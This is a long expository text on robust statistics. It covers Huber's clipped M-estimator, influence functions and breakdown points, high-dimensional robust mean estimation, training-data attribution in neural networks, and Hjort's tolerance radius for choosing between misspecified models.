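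We can think of the problem as a game in which the statistician chooses ψ to make V small, and an opponent then chooses a symmetric F in the neighbourhood to make V large. The average does badly because its V is (1 − ε) plus ε times the variance of H, and the opponent can make that variance as large as they like.

Huber's solution is the clipped function

ψₖ(r) = r if |r| ≤ k, k if r > k, and −k if r < −k.

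It treats small deviations as the average does and limits the effect of large ones. The proof that it is optimal takes two steps.

First, suppose the statistician has chosen ψₖ. A contaminating reading can do the most harm by lying beyond ±k, where ψₖ² has its largest value, k², and the slope ψₖ′ is zero. The opponent's best result is therefore

[(1 − ε)E[ψₖ(Z)²] + εk²] / [(1 − ε)P(|Z| < k)]²,

where Z is standard normal. Any symmetric contamination that lies entirely beyond ±k achieves this value, and moving it farther out makes no difference.

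Now suppose that the opponent has chosen the density

f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,
f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k) exp(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k,

where φ is the standard normal density. This is the *least favourable distribution*, and it has a normal centre and exponential tails. Its contamination lies entirely beyond ±k, so it achieves the opponent's best result against ψₖ. And because −f₀′/f₀ is exactly ψₖ, the clipped estimator is maximum likelihood for f₀. No other M-estimator has a smaller large-sample variance under f₀, so neither player can gain by changing their choice.

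The constant k follows from the requirement that f₀ has total probability 1:

2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k = 1/(1 − ε).

Solving this equation for several values of ε gives the following table.

| ε | k | Efficiency if the data are exactly normal | Worst n × variance in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.945 | 98.8% | 1.07 |
| 0.058 | 1.345 | 95.0% | 1.29 |
| 0.10 | 1.14 | 92.5% | 1.49 |
| 0.20 | 0.862 | 87.8% | 2.05 |

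Many analysts use k = 1.345 because it gives 95 percent efficiency when the data are normal. The table shows that this k is also the best choice against 5.8 percent contamination. At ε = 0.10, the worst-case asymptotic variance is 1.49 for the best clipped estimator, 1.94 for the median and infinite for the average.

In practice nobody knows ε, but a wrong guess raises the worst-case asymptotic variance only slightly. If an analyst uses k = 1.345 and the contamination is really 10 percent, that variance is 1.50, compared with 1.49 for the best choice, k = 1.14. In Tukey's mixture, which is milder than the worst case, the estimator with k = 1.14 has an asymptotic variance of 1.31 at ε = 0.1, compared with 1.80 for the average.

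The tails of f₀ are much lighter than Huber had expected. At ε = 0.10, about half of the least favourable contamination lies within 2.7 standard deviations of the centre, where a single bad reading is hard to tell from a good one. A few enormous values would do less harm, because clipping easily limits their influence.

### Computing the estimate

M-estimates are easy to compute because, as Kafadar notes, one can find them by averaging repeatedly with changing weights. If we define the weight of a reading as w = ψₖ(r)/r, where r is its distance from the current estimate, the equation for T becomes a weighted average:

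T = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

A reading within the clipping limit has weight 1, and a reading beyond it has a weight equal to the limit divided by its distance from T. The weights depend on T, so the computation starts with a guess for T, finds the weights, calculates a new T and repeats until T stops changing.

The theory so far takes σ as known and equal to 1. In practice σ must be estimated from the data, and that estimate must also be robust. A common choice is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.483 so that it matches σ for normal data. The surveyor's readings with the copying error are 100.02, 99.98, 100.01, 99.97 and 110.02. The median is 100.01 and the distances from it are 0.01, 0.03, 0, 0.04 and 10.01. Their median is 0.03, so the estimate of σ is 0.044 metres. With k = 1.345, the clipping limit is 0.060 metres.

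Starting from the ordinary average, which the error has pulled up to 102.00, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Current estimate | Weights of the four good readings | Weight of 110.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 102.00 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 100.58 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 100.15 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.006 |
| 100.04 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.006 |
| 100.01 | 1 | 0.006 |

At first all five readings look far from the estimate, but the bad one is farthest away and gets the smallest weight. Each step then moves the estimate closer to the other four, whose weights rise to 1. The estimate settles at 100.01.

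The bad reading still pulls the estimate up by 1.5 centimetres from 99.995, the average of the other four readings, as if the surveyor had written 100.07. But this effect no longer depends on the size of the error. If the surveyor had written 1,100.02, the estimate would still be 100.01, while the ordinary average would be 300.00.

The robust estimate of σ is essential here because the ordinary standard deviation of these readings, 4 metres, would put the clipping limit at 5.4 metres and the final estimate at 101.34. The derivation assumes that σ is known, so it does not solve this problem. Course slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2015) credit Li and Zamar with solving the version with unknown σ in 1991.

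Hampel proposed a function that rises like Huber's but then falls gradually back to zero, so that very distant readings get no weight. For these data it gives 99.995, the average of the four good readings. However, the starting point matters more than it does with Huber's function. If the calculation started from 102.00, every reading would be far enough away to get zero weight, so one has to start from something like the median.

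Hampel thinks that many statisticians avoided disaster by deleting outliers and averaging the rest, and that any halfway reasonable rule for rejecting readings will prevent the worst. But the choice of rule matters. A popular one rejects readings more than three standard deviations from the average. It can never reject anything in a sample of five, because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation, so no reading can lie more than two standard deviations from the average, however wrong it is. The reading of 110.02 lies exactly that far away. People who inspect the data do better than this rule, but not necessarily as well as a good estimator. When Relles and Rogers tested several statisticians on data with outliers in 1977, they avoided catastrophic errors but were less accurate than the better M-estimators. Unlike deletion, clipping also avoids an all-or-nothing decision about a doubtful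 reading.

### Lopsided errors and small samples

Huber's opponent may use only symmetric contamination. This is a serious restriction, because real blunders are often in one direction. A tape that snags on a bush makes the distance look too long, never too short. Huber calls the assumption of exact symmetry "repugnant" and says it violates the spirit of robustness.

Huber assumed symmetric contamination because asymmetric contamination biases the estimate. If 10 percent of the readings lie far out on one side, the clipped estimator with k = 1.14 is off by about 0.17σ, even with unlimited data. The median is off by 0.14σ, the smallest worst-case bias that any reasonable estimator of location can achieve. Random error shrinks as the sample grows but bias doesn't, so with enough data only the bias would matter and the median would always be the best choice. Huber replies that random error is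 usually the larger problem at realistic sample sizes and contamination rates, so one can optimise under symmetry and then check that the result still works well without it.

The large-sample formulas support this reply only partly. With 1 percent of the readings far out on one side, the median has a lower mean squared error than the clipped estimator only above about 2,000 readings. With 10 percent, the threshold is about 50 readings, which is a common sample size. The difference between 0.17σ and 0.14σ is small, though, and both estimators are far better than the average, whose bias has no limit. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) later dropped the symmetry assumption and looked for estimators that minimise a combination of bias and variance.

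Huber thinks people have worried too much about symmetry and too little about sample size. If 1 percent of readings are bad, a sample of 10 contains no bad readings about 90 percent of the time, while a sample of 1,000 contains about 10. A theory for infinitely large samples might therefore be irrelevant to a sample of 10.

He answered both worries with a theory for samples of a fixed size. Instead of asking for the smallest variance, it asks how often the estimate misses the true value θ by more than a chosen margin a. The best estimator has the smallest α for which

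P(T < θ − a) ≤ α and P(T > θ + a) ≤ α

hold for every distribution in the neighbourhood, symmetric or not. Bias now counts only as one more way of missing by more than a. The solution is again an estimator with a clipped ψ. Its constant k depends on ε and a but not on the number of readings, so the same clipping suits a sample of 10 and a sample of 1,000 if the margin is the same. Huber regrets that this result attracted much less attention than the large-sample theory, and suspects that its unfamiliar form of interval estimate put people off.

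### When the tail is the target

Another objection is that the *Gauss–Markov theorem* seems to justify the average without assuming normality. The theorem states that, for any error distribution with a finite variance, the average has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimators that are weighted sums of the readings with fixed weights. Hampel replies that fixed weights are far too severe a restriction. They exclude the clipped estimator, whose weights depend on the data. He also rejects the assumption that people always want the expected value of the observations, however wrong the observations are. The surveyor wants the length of the field, not the long-run average of notebook entries that may include copying errors.

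This reply doesn't cover cases like the income-tax forecast, where the large values are real and the target is their average. Limiting their influence then biases the estimate. Suppose waiting times at a clinic follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 and the robust σ described above converges to about 0.83 hours, between the median of 0.69 and the mean of 1. A manager who multiplied 0.83 by the number of patients would underestimate the total waiting time by 17 percent, and collecting more data wouldn't remove the bias.

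Hampel has no real solution for such cases. He suggests looking for a suitable parametric model or, where the problem permits, cutting off the distribution at some point. Otherwise, he says, one can only take great care over the tails and "hope and pray". He maintains that these cases are much rarer than people naively believe. That may be true of laboratory measurements, but totals and averages of skewed quantities are routine in insurance and public finance, so anyone using a robust estimate there should state clearly what it estimates.

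### Diagnostics for large departures, robustness for small ones

Robust estimators complement model checking. In Huber's view, diagnostics and better modelling should handle departures large enough to detect, and robust methods should protect against those too small to detect.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 readings from Tukey's mixture and knows σ for the narrower population. Without contamination, about 2.7 readings should lie more than 3σ from the centre. With 10 percent contamination the expected number is 34, which is too many to overlook, and the analyst should find out where they came from. With 1 percent contamination the expected number is only 5.8, and exactly normal data produce six or more such readings about 6 percent of the time. Few people would abandon the normal model on that evidence, yet at 1 percent contamination the relative variance of the standard deviation is already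 44 percent larger than that of the mean deviation.

More data make smaller departures from the model detectable, but they don't remove the need for a robust estimator. The smallest contaminated fraction ε that standard tests can detect shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the standard error. One-sided contamination causes a bias roughly proportional to ε, so contamination just too small to detect can cause a bias of about the same order as the standard error, whether the sample has a hundred readings or a million.

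A robust estimator protects against departures from the normal model, but it loses a few percent of efficiency when the data are exactly normal. Tukey thought that people who use a procedure, unlike those who design it, should regard all efficiencies between 90 and 100 percent as nearly the same. He also cared little which robust method they used, as long as they used one. He advised them to calculate both a classical and a robust estimate routinely, and to think hard when the two differ enough to matter. The surveyor's average is 102.00 metres and the robust estimate is 100.01 metres, and a difference of about two metres is a good reason to check the notebook again.

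Statisticians disagreed more about how large a departure an estimator should be designed for. Box thought the protection belonged in the model rather than in the estimator. Tukey moved on to very heavy tails, and many people came to think robustness meant good performance across the widest possible range of heavy-tailed distributions. Huber still preferred the original aim of stability close to the model. When a group at Princeton compared more than 60 estimators of location in 1970 and 1971, he had to persuade Tukey to include the t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which Tukey considered too close to the normal. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution's tails were too long to be of practical interest.

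## Measuring sensitivity: the influence function and the breakdown point

Huber solved his game for one problem, estimating the centre of a nearly normal population. Most estimators do not come from such a solution, but an analyst still wants to know how far bad data can move them. Hampel treated an estimator as a function whose input is a whole distribution, and studied it like any other function.

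The average of five readings depends only on their distribution, which puts probability 1/5 on each. If T(F) is the mean of a distribution F, the sample average is T of the sample's distribution, and it approaches T of the population's distribution as the sample grows. Medians and M-estimates can be written the same way, each with its own T.

Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, proved that an estimator is robust if its functional T is continuous, so that a small change in the distribution changes T only slightly. He measured changes by the *Prokhorov distance*. Roughly, two distributions are within ε of each other if we can turn one into the other by moving a share ε of the probability as far as we like and the rest by no more than ε. This distance covers both rounding and gross errors, whereas Huber's contamination neighbourhood excludes rounding. The mean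 is not continuous, because moving a tiny share of the probability far enough can change the mean by any amount.

Clarke points out in *A Remark on Robustness and Weak Continuity of M-Estimators* that the median is continuous at the normal distribution but not at every distribution nearby. If we move every value between −0.1 and 0.1 in a standard normal population to the nearer of those two endpoints, half the probability lies at −0.1 or below and half at 0.1 or above. Shifting an arbitrarily small amount of probability from one side to the other then makes the median jump by 0.2. Clarke shows that Tukey's bisquare estimator, whose ψ function returns smoothly to zero for distant readings, has no such jumps near the model. Still, a jump of a fifth of a standard deviation is rarely a reason to give up the median.

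### The influence function

Continuity is a yes-or-no property. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) repeats Huber's comparison of robustness to the stability of a bridge. Engineers want a small disturbance to have a small effect, but they also want to know how large the effect is and how much disturbance the bridge can take before it breaks.

The *influence function* measures the size of the effect. It is the rate at which an estimate changes when a little probability is added at one point x:

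IF(x) = limit of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t as t goes to 0,

where Δₓ is the distribution with all its probability at x.

For the mean, the new value is (1 − t)μ + tx, so the change is t(x − μ) and

IF(x) = x − μ.

It grows without limit as x moves away.

For the median m, suppose that x lies above it. The new median m′ must have half the probability below it, so (1 − t)F(m′) = 1/2, which makes F(m′) about 1/2 + t/2. Near m, F rises at a rate equal to the density f(m), so m′ is about m + t/(2f(m)). By symmetry, a point below m has the opposite effect, and

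IF(x) = sign(x − m) / (2f(m)).

Only the side on which x lies matters. For a normal population the value is ±1.25σ.

Huber's estimate T solves E ψₖ(X − T) = 0. After the addition, the new value T′ solves

(1 − t) E ψₖ(X − T′) + t ψₖ(x − T′) = 0.

The expectation in the first term is close to −(T′ − T) E ψₖ′(X − T), because it was zero at T. Solving for the change and dividing by t gives

IF(x) = ψₖ(x − T) / E ψₖ′(X − T).

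The influence function therefore has the same shape as ψₖ. It rises in a straight line in the middle and is flat on both sides. With k = 1.345 and standard normal data, the denominator is the probability that an observation lies within ±1.345, which is 0.82, so the flat parts are at ±1.64.

The *gross-error sensitivity* is the largest absolute value of the influence function. It is infinite for the mean, 1.64σ for this version of Huber's estimator and 1.25σ for the median. Hampel proved that the median has the smallest sensitivity in a very broad class of M-estimators of location.

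The influence function also gives an estimator's precision. In large samples, the error of an estimate is approximately the average of the influence function over the n readings, so its variance is approximately the mean of IF² divided by n. For the median of standard normal data, the mean of IF² is 1.2533² ≈ 1.57, so the variance is about 1.57/n.

Hampel asked which estimator has the smallest variance at the model if its gross-error sensitivity must stay below a chosen bound. For the centre of a normal population, the answer is again Huber's clipped function, with a smaller k for a stricter bound. Hampel's method also works for other parameters. It shifts the maximum-likelihood score by a constant and then clips it, choosing the constant so that the clipped score has mean zero. For the standard deviation of a normal population with known mean, this limits how much each reading's squared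 deviation from the mean can contribute.

### The breakdown point and the maximum bias

The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the average, it approaches zero as the sample grows, because a single bad reading is enough at any sample size. Two bad readings among the surveyor's five cannot move the median outside the range of the other three, but three bad readings can move it anywhere. The median's breakdown point approaches 1/2 as the sample grows. A trimmed mean has a breakdown point equal to the share of readings it removes from each end.

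No estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data can have a breakdown point above 1/2. Suppose half the readings are near 0 and the other half near a million. Either half might be the bad one, so an estimator that stays near the good half in one case must be badly wrong in the other.

Hampel also compares the breakdown points of several estimators of spread. The breakdown point is 0 for the standard deviation, the mean deviation and the range, 1/4 for the interquartile range, and 1/2 for the median distance from the median. Rules for deleting outliers can be judged by their breakdown points too, and Hampel notes that some of these rules cannot reject one distant outlier among 20 readings.

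An estimate can of course be far enough off to matter well before it breaks down. The *maximum bias* is the largest error, with unlimited data, that contamination of a given share ε can cause. For the median of standard normal data, the worst contamination lies entirely on one side. If it lies on the right, the median b satisfies (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, so

b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

At ε = 0.1 this gives the worst-case bias of 0.14 standard deviations mentioned earlier.

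No estimator that shifts along with the data can have a maximum bias below 0.14 under 10 percent contamination. To see why, consider two normal curves with standard deviation 1, one centred at −0.14 and the other at 0.14. Taking the higher of the two curves at each x and multiplying it by 0.9 gives a curve with area 1, apart from rounding, so it is the density of a distribution. This distribution can be described equally well as either of the two normal distributions with 10 percent contamination. An estimator gives the same estimate under both descriptions, so it must miss one of the two centres by at least 0.14.

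The following table compares four estimators for a normal population, in units of its standard deviation. The clipped estimator is Huber's with k = 1.28 and known σ.

| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Breakdown point | Worst bias at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Median | 1.25 | 1/2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Clipped | 1.60 | 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
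| 10% trimmed mean | 1.60 | 1/10 | 0.09 | 0.21 | infinite |

For small ε, the worst bias is roughly ε times the gross-error sensitivity. Loh repeats a rule of thumb that this approximation tends to be quite accurate for ε up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, the approximation is 13 percent too low at a quarter of the breakdown point and 27 percent too low at half.

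### Where each measure fails

The last two rows of the table have the same gross-error sensitivity because the 10 percent trimmed mean and Huber's estimator with k = 1.28 have the same influence function at the normal distribution. They are equally precise on clean data and respond identically to a tiny amount of contamination, so the influence function alone gives no reason to prefer either. But 20 percent contamination can shift the trimmed mean arbitrarily far, while it shifts Huber's estimator by at most 0.41σ.

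Huber makes the stronger criticism that a bounded influence function at the model does not guarantee stability even very close to the model. He mentions counterexamples among estimators that average the ordered readings with fixed weights. A simple one gives each reading a weight proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its rank as a share of the sample, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The extreme readings get almost no weight, and at the normal distribution the gross-error sensitivity is 1.69, about the same as for Huber's estimator. But if 1 percent of the readings lie far out on one side, they have a combined weight of about 0.0003. They move the estimate by about 0.3σ if they are 1,000σ away, although the gross-error sensitivity suggests at most 0.017σ. The error grows without limit as the distance increases, so the breakdown point is zero. The influence function does not reveal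 this because it is a derivative at zero contamination, and the combined weight, which shrinks with the square of the contaminated share, has zero slope there.

Huber therefore recommends checking at least the breakdown point of any estimator derived from an influence function. But a high breakdown point does not guarantee good behaviour either, and the clearest examples come from regression.

When we fit a line, an observation's influence is the product of two factors. One depends on its residual, the vertical gap between the point and the line, and the other depends on its input x. Clipping the residuals limits only the first factor, so a single bad observation with a very distant x can still pull the line toward itself. Statisticians call a point with a distant x a *leverage point*. Hampel stresses that leverage points may be the most informative observations in the data or the most harmful,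 so someone should check each one separately.

One remedy is to give distant inputs less weight as well. This bounds the influence function, but Ricardo Maronna and others found that the "nice" procedures of this type have breakdown points of at most 1/p, where p is the number of parameters. With 20 parameters, such a procedure can tolerate at most 5 percent bad data.

*Least median of squares*, which Hampel and Peter Rousseeuw proposed, avoids this limit by minimising the median of the squared residuals instead of their mean. Its breakdown point approaches 1/2 in large samples, so the estimate stays bounded even if nearly half the points are moved anywhere. But its typical error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes eight times as much data rather than four. Its efficiency relative to least squares on clean data therefore falls toward zero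 as the sample grows. The computing time also grows exponentially with p.

S-estimators, a later family, choose the line that minimizes a robust measure of the spread of the residuals. They recover the usual rate of convergence and can be highly efficient when the model holds. But their solutions are unique and continuous only under certain conditions, and Huber thinks this flaw is unavoidable. He also cites Laurie Davies, who argued in 1993 that all known high-breakdown regression estimators are inherently unstable.

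Huber's own example shows how such instability arises. Suppose we measure y 50 times at x = 0 and 50 times at x = 1. If half the readings at one end are bad, nobody can tell where the line should pass at that end, so the best possible breakdown point is about 1/4. If we then move the inputs very slightly, so that no two are equal, the breakdown point of least median of squares jumps to nearly 1/2, although the data are no more informative in any practical sense. The estimator achieves this by extrapolation, since it can take the slope from the tight cluster of points at one end and ignore most of the readings at the other. If two points in the cluster are 0.002 apart, a rounding error of 0.005 in one of their y values changes the slope of the line through them by 2.5, so the line misses by about 2.5 at the far end.

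Such estimators give up stability against small errors in most of the data, which are almost certain to occur, to protect against rare gross errors in nearly half of it. They seem a poor choice on their own, but they can be useful as a starting point. Víctor Yohai's MM-estimators begin with an initial fit, robustly estimate the spread of its residuals, and then compute an M-estimate with that spread fixed. Huber also thinks breakdown points are most useful in small samples. With thousands of observations and a third of them bad, he would rather study the bad ones and model them as a second population.

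### Many dimensions

Suppose each observation is a list of d numbers, and we estimate the centre of the population by taking the median of each coordinate separately. With 10 percent contamination, each median can be off by up to 0.14σ, and an opponent can shift them all by that much at once. By Pythagoras, the total error is then 0.14σ√d, which is 1.4σ in 100 dimensions and 14σ in 10,000.

Some of this error is avoidable. If we project the data onto any single direction, the contaminated share is still 10 percent, so the median along that direction is off by at most 0.14σ. It is harder to find one point that is near the middle in every direction at once. Tukey proposed measuring how central a point is by its *depth*. Every flat boundary through the point cuts the data in two, and the depth is the smallest share of the data on either side of any such cut. *Tukey's median* is the deepest point.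 According to a theorem in Loh's notes, its error with unlimited normal data and 10 percent contamination is at most 0.52σ, whether d is 2 or 10,000.

The time needed to compute it grows roughly as n^(d−1), so 100 observations in 10 dimensions would take on the order of 10¹⁸ steps. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes the same conflict between robustness and computing time for the minimum volume ellipsoid, a multivariate counterpart of the interquartile range, and reports that quick approximations to it work poorly in high dimensions.

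In 2016 two groups found algorithms that avoid the conflict. Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues assumed a tougher opponent than Huber's, one who looks at the clean sample before corrupting part of it. They developed the *filter*, which uses the fact that a small share of the data can shift the mean a long way only by making the data unusually spread out in the direction of the shift. Loh's version works as follows.

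1. Give every observation the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the weighted covariance matrix, and find the direction in which the variance is largest.
3. If that variance is below a threshold, stop and report the weighted mean.
4. Otherwise, score each observation by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Multiply its weight by 1 minus its score divided by the largest score, and go back to step 2.

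Every pass removes at least one observation completely. The good observations have a limited variance, so when the total variance is far above that limit, the bad ones must account for most of the total score, and most of the weight removed comes from them. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) proves that every pass of its filter brings the sample closer to a clean one.

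For example, suppose we have 1,000 observations in 100 dimensions. The coordinates of 900 of them are independent standard normal, and the other 100 all sit at the point whose coordinates are all 1. That point is at a distance of 10 from the true centre, but a typical good observation is about as far away, so a rule that rejects distant points would not single out the bad ones. The bad points move the average by 0.1 in every coordinate, which is a distance of 1.0. The coordinatewise median has an even larger error of 1.4.

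The filter finds a variance of about 9.9 along the diagonal, compared with about 1 in a typical direction. The mean there is at 1 and the bad points are at 10, so each bad point has a score of 81, while the good points have an average score of about 2. After one pass, the bad points have no weight and the good points have kept about 97.5 percent of theirs. The error that the contamination causes along the diagonal has fallen from 1.0 to about 0.03, much less than the sampling error of about 0.33 across all 100 dimensions.

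For contaminated normal data, the filter's error is of order ε√log(1/ε) and does not grow with the dimension if the sample size is at least of order d log d. Tukey's median has a slightly smaller error, of order ε. The second group, Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, assumed an opponent who adds bad observations but cannot replace good ones. They looked for the directions that contamination had affected and applied along them a robust one-dimensional estimate, such as the median.

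These methods also have limits. Setting the threshold in step 3 requires some knowledge of the spread of the good data, much as Huber's estimator needs σ, and the guarantees usually hold only when ε is well below one half. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) removes the second limit with a different polynomial-time method that attains the optimal error rate for every ε below one half.

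Recent work has mostly reduced computing time and relaxed the assumption of normality. According to *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026), some estimators now run in nearly linear time, with a corruption error close to the theoretical limit for broad classes of distributions. But no polynomial-time method is known for computing a multivariate trimmed mean that attains the optimal rate. Robust testing is also less developed than robust estimation. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) notes that the finite-sample theory of robust tests for a mean still deals largely with normal-type models.

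Another branch of research studies contamination in which an observation's value affects whether it goes missing. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) largely settles how hard it is to estimate the mean of a spherical normal population in this setting. It leaves open how to trade extra data for less computing time in other problems of this kind.

### Tracing a neural network's outputs to its training data

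Machine-learning researchers have put the influence function to a different use. They take a trained neural network and ask which training examples did most to produce a particular output. Training looks for parameters θ̂ that minimise an average loss, so the network is roughly an M-estimate with a very large number of parameters. The formula for Huber's estimator carries over, with a matrix in place of the denominator. If a training example z gets a little extra weight t, the parameters change by about

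−t H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing one of n examples corresponds to t = −1/n. Multiplying the result by the gradient of an output predicts how that output would have changed, without retraining the network.

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang tested such predictions in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) by removing examples and retraining. The predictions were very accurate for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, and for a small convolutional network they had a correlation of 0.86 with the real changes. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the predictions were often wrong for deeper networks. The derivation assumes that training has reached a single well-defined minimum, but engineers usually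 stop training earlier, and a large network has many minima. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that for such networks the formula comes closer to the effect of reweighting an example while holding the network near its current parameters and predictions than to the effect of retraining, which it approximates poorly.

Large models add another difficulty, because H has one row for every parameter. Grosse and colleagues (2023) used a structured approximation to H to study language models with up to 52 billion parameters, for which retraining takes too much compute to check many of the results. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom report that earlier methods' estimates for large networks often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Their method differentiates through the whole training run instead of assuming that it ended at a minimum, and they report that its predictions are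 nearly optimal. This suggests that the main problem is the assumption about training rather than the use of a derivative. If nobody has checked the estimates for a large model by retraining, a list of influential examples is a reasonable guide to what to investigate, but weak evidence that those examples caused the output.

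## When a simple false model estimates better than a larger true one

Robust estimators limit the harm from a false assumption. An analyst who knows which assumption is false can also drop it by adding a parameter for whatever the model leaves out. The larger model may be true, but its estimates can be worse than the smaller model's because the analyst must estimate one more parameter from the same data.

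Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and adding a parameter that belongs in the model usually reduces the bias but increases the variance.

### A parabola with noise

Suppose again that y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly over (0, 1), but each reading now has a random error with standard deviation 1. We want to estimate the average output at x = 1, which is 1. The best straight line is y = x − 1/6, so the line's estimate centres on 5/6, and its squared bias is 1/36 however many readings we have. With n readings, its variance is about 4/n. A quadratic model includes the true curve, so its estimate has no bias, but its variance is about 9/n.

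| Readings | Mean squared error of the line | Mean squared error of the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.108 | 0.180 |
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.090 |
| 180 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.009 |

With 100 readings, the false linear model is more accurate on average than the true quadratic. The two are equally accurate at 180 readings, and beyond that the quadratic is better.

The line and the quadratic also tie at n = 180 when we estimate other quantities, because the line's squared bias equals the quadratic's extra variance at that sample size. For the curve's value at x = 0.5, these are 1/144 and 1.25/n. For its slope at x = 1, they are 1 and 180/n.

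### Hjort's tolerance radius

*Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (Hjort, 2026) shows that this agreement is not a coincidence. The paper went online in 2026, but Hjort presumably wrote it around 1993, the date of its newest references. He compares a small model with a larger one that has one more parameter, γ. The small model fixes γ at a value γ₀. For example, if the small model is a straight line and γ is the curvature, γ₀ is zero.

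If γ stays fixed while n grows, only the bias matters in the end, so the larger model always wins. That is no help to someone with 100 readings. Hjort therefore studies departures that shrink as the sample grows,

γ = γ₀ + δ/√n,

so that bias and random error keep the same relative size. This is a mathematical device for approximating what happens in a finite sample. It doesn't mean that a population moves closer to the model when people collect more data.

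Let γ̂ be the estimate of γ in the larger model and κ/√n its standard error. In large samples, the two models' estimates of a quantity μ differ by a simple correction:

large-model estimate ≈ small-model estimate − b(γ̂ − γ₀).

Here b is the bias in μ that each unit of departure causes, so the small model's estimate has bias b(γ − γ₀). The correction removes this bias on average, but it brings in the random error of γ̂. That error is uncorrelated with the small model's estimate, so it adds b²κ²/n to the variance. The small model is therefore better when

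b²(γ − γ₀)² < b²κ²/n, or |γ − γ₀| < κ/√n.

Only b depends on what we are estimating, and it cancels. Hjort calls the limit κ/√n the *tolerance radius*. The straight line is the better choice if the true curvature is smaller than the standard error of the estimated curvature. In the parabola example, that standard error is √180/√n and the curvature is 1, so the two models tie at n = 180. (Hjort gives √80 instead of √180 for this kind of example, which seems to overlook the intercept.) If b is zero, as it is for the slope at x = 0.5, the two models do equally well whatever the curvature.

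A test at the 5 percent level detects a departure as large as the tolerance radius only about 17 percent of the time. As the departure grows, the small model therefore stops being better well before an analyst would usually notice that it is false.

The range also narrows as the sample grows. The next table gives the largest curvature at which the straight line still estimates better than the parabola in the earlier example. It also gives Hjort's result that, when the errors follow a t-distribution, the normal model estimates better than the t model only if the degrees of freedom exceed 1.458√n.

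| Readings | Largest tolerated curvature | Fewest tolerated degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 15 |
| 400 | 0.67 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 146 |

Jeffreys found 5 to 9 degrees of freedom in careful measurements. By Hjort's formula, the normal model would then give better estimates of the standard deviation, or of anything else that depends on the tails, only up to somewhere between 12 and 38 readings, though a large-sample formula is only a rough guide at these sizes. The tolerance for unequal variances is also low. With two groups of 50, assuming equal variances improves estimates only if the variances differ by less than about 28 percent, and Hjort counts unequal variances among the dangerous departures.

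When there are several extra parameters, which model estimates better can depend on the target. The small model is still better for every target within some region, but that region is smaller. With three extra parameters, the 5 percent test has a power of only about 12 percent at the region's border. For any one target, the small model is better over a much wider region, because only one combination of the departures affects that target.

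### A better estimate with a worse interval

The straight line gives the better estimate at x = 1 with 100 readings, but its nominal 95 percent confidence interval covers the true value only about 87 percent of the time, because the estimate has a bias of 0.17 and a standard error of 0.2. Hjort proves that the coverage of such an interval is below its nominal level unless the small model is exactly true or b is zero. Subtracting an estimate of the bias doesn't help, since it turns the small model's estimate back into the large model's. He suggests reporting the small model's estimate with an interval from a bootstrap based on the larger model.

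Following the rule can be right for each study but make the average of many studies less accurate. Suppose ten teams each take 100 readings of the parabola and fit a line, as the rule recommends. Averaging their ten estimates cancels most of the random error but leaves the shared bias. The average has a mean squared error of 0.032, compared with 0.009 if every team had fitted the quadratic.

### Choosing when nobody knows the departure

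The tolerance radius applies to the true departure, which the analyst doesn't know. The data provide only Z, the estimated departure divided by its standard error, and Z has a random error of about 1. Two popular rules for using Z are Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and Gideon Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both take twice the maximised log-likelihood and subtract a penalty for each parameter, which is 2 for AIC and log n for BIC. An extra parameter raises twice the maximised log-likelihood by about Z², so an analyst using AIC adds it when Z² exceeds 2, and one using BIC when Z² exceeds log n.

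The penalties differ because the two criteria have different purposes. AIC is meant to find the model that, once fitted, will be closest to the population in Kullback-Leibler divergence. On average, a parameter that fits only noise raises the log-likelihood of the data used for fitting by half a unit and lowers that of a fresh sample of the same size by half a unit. The log-likelihood therefore overstates the fit by one unit per parameter, or two units on the doubled scale. BIC is meant to find the true model, assuming it is among the candidates, and its log n comes from an approximation to each model's posterior probability.

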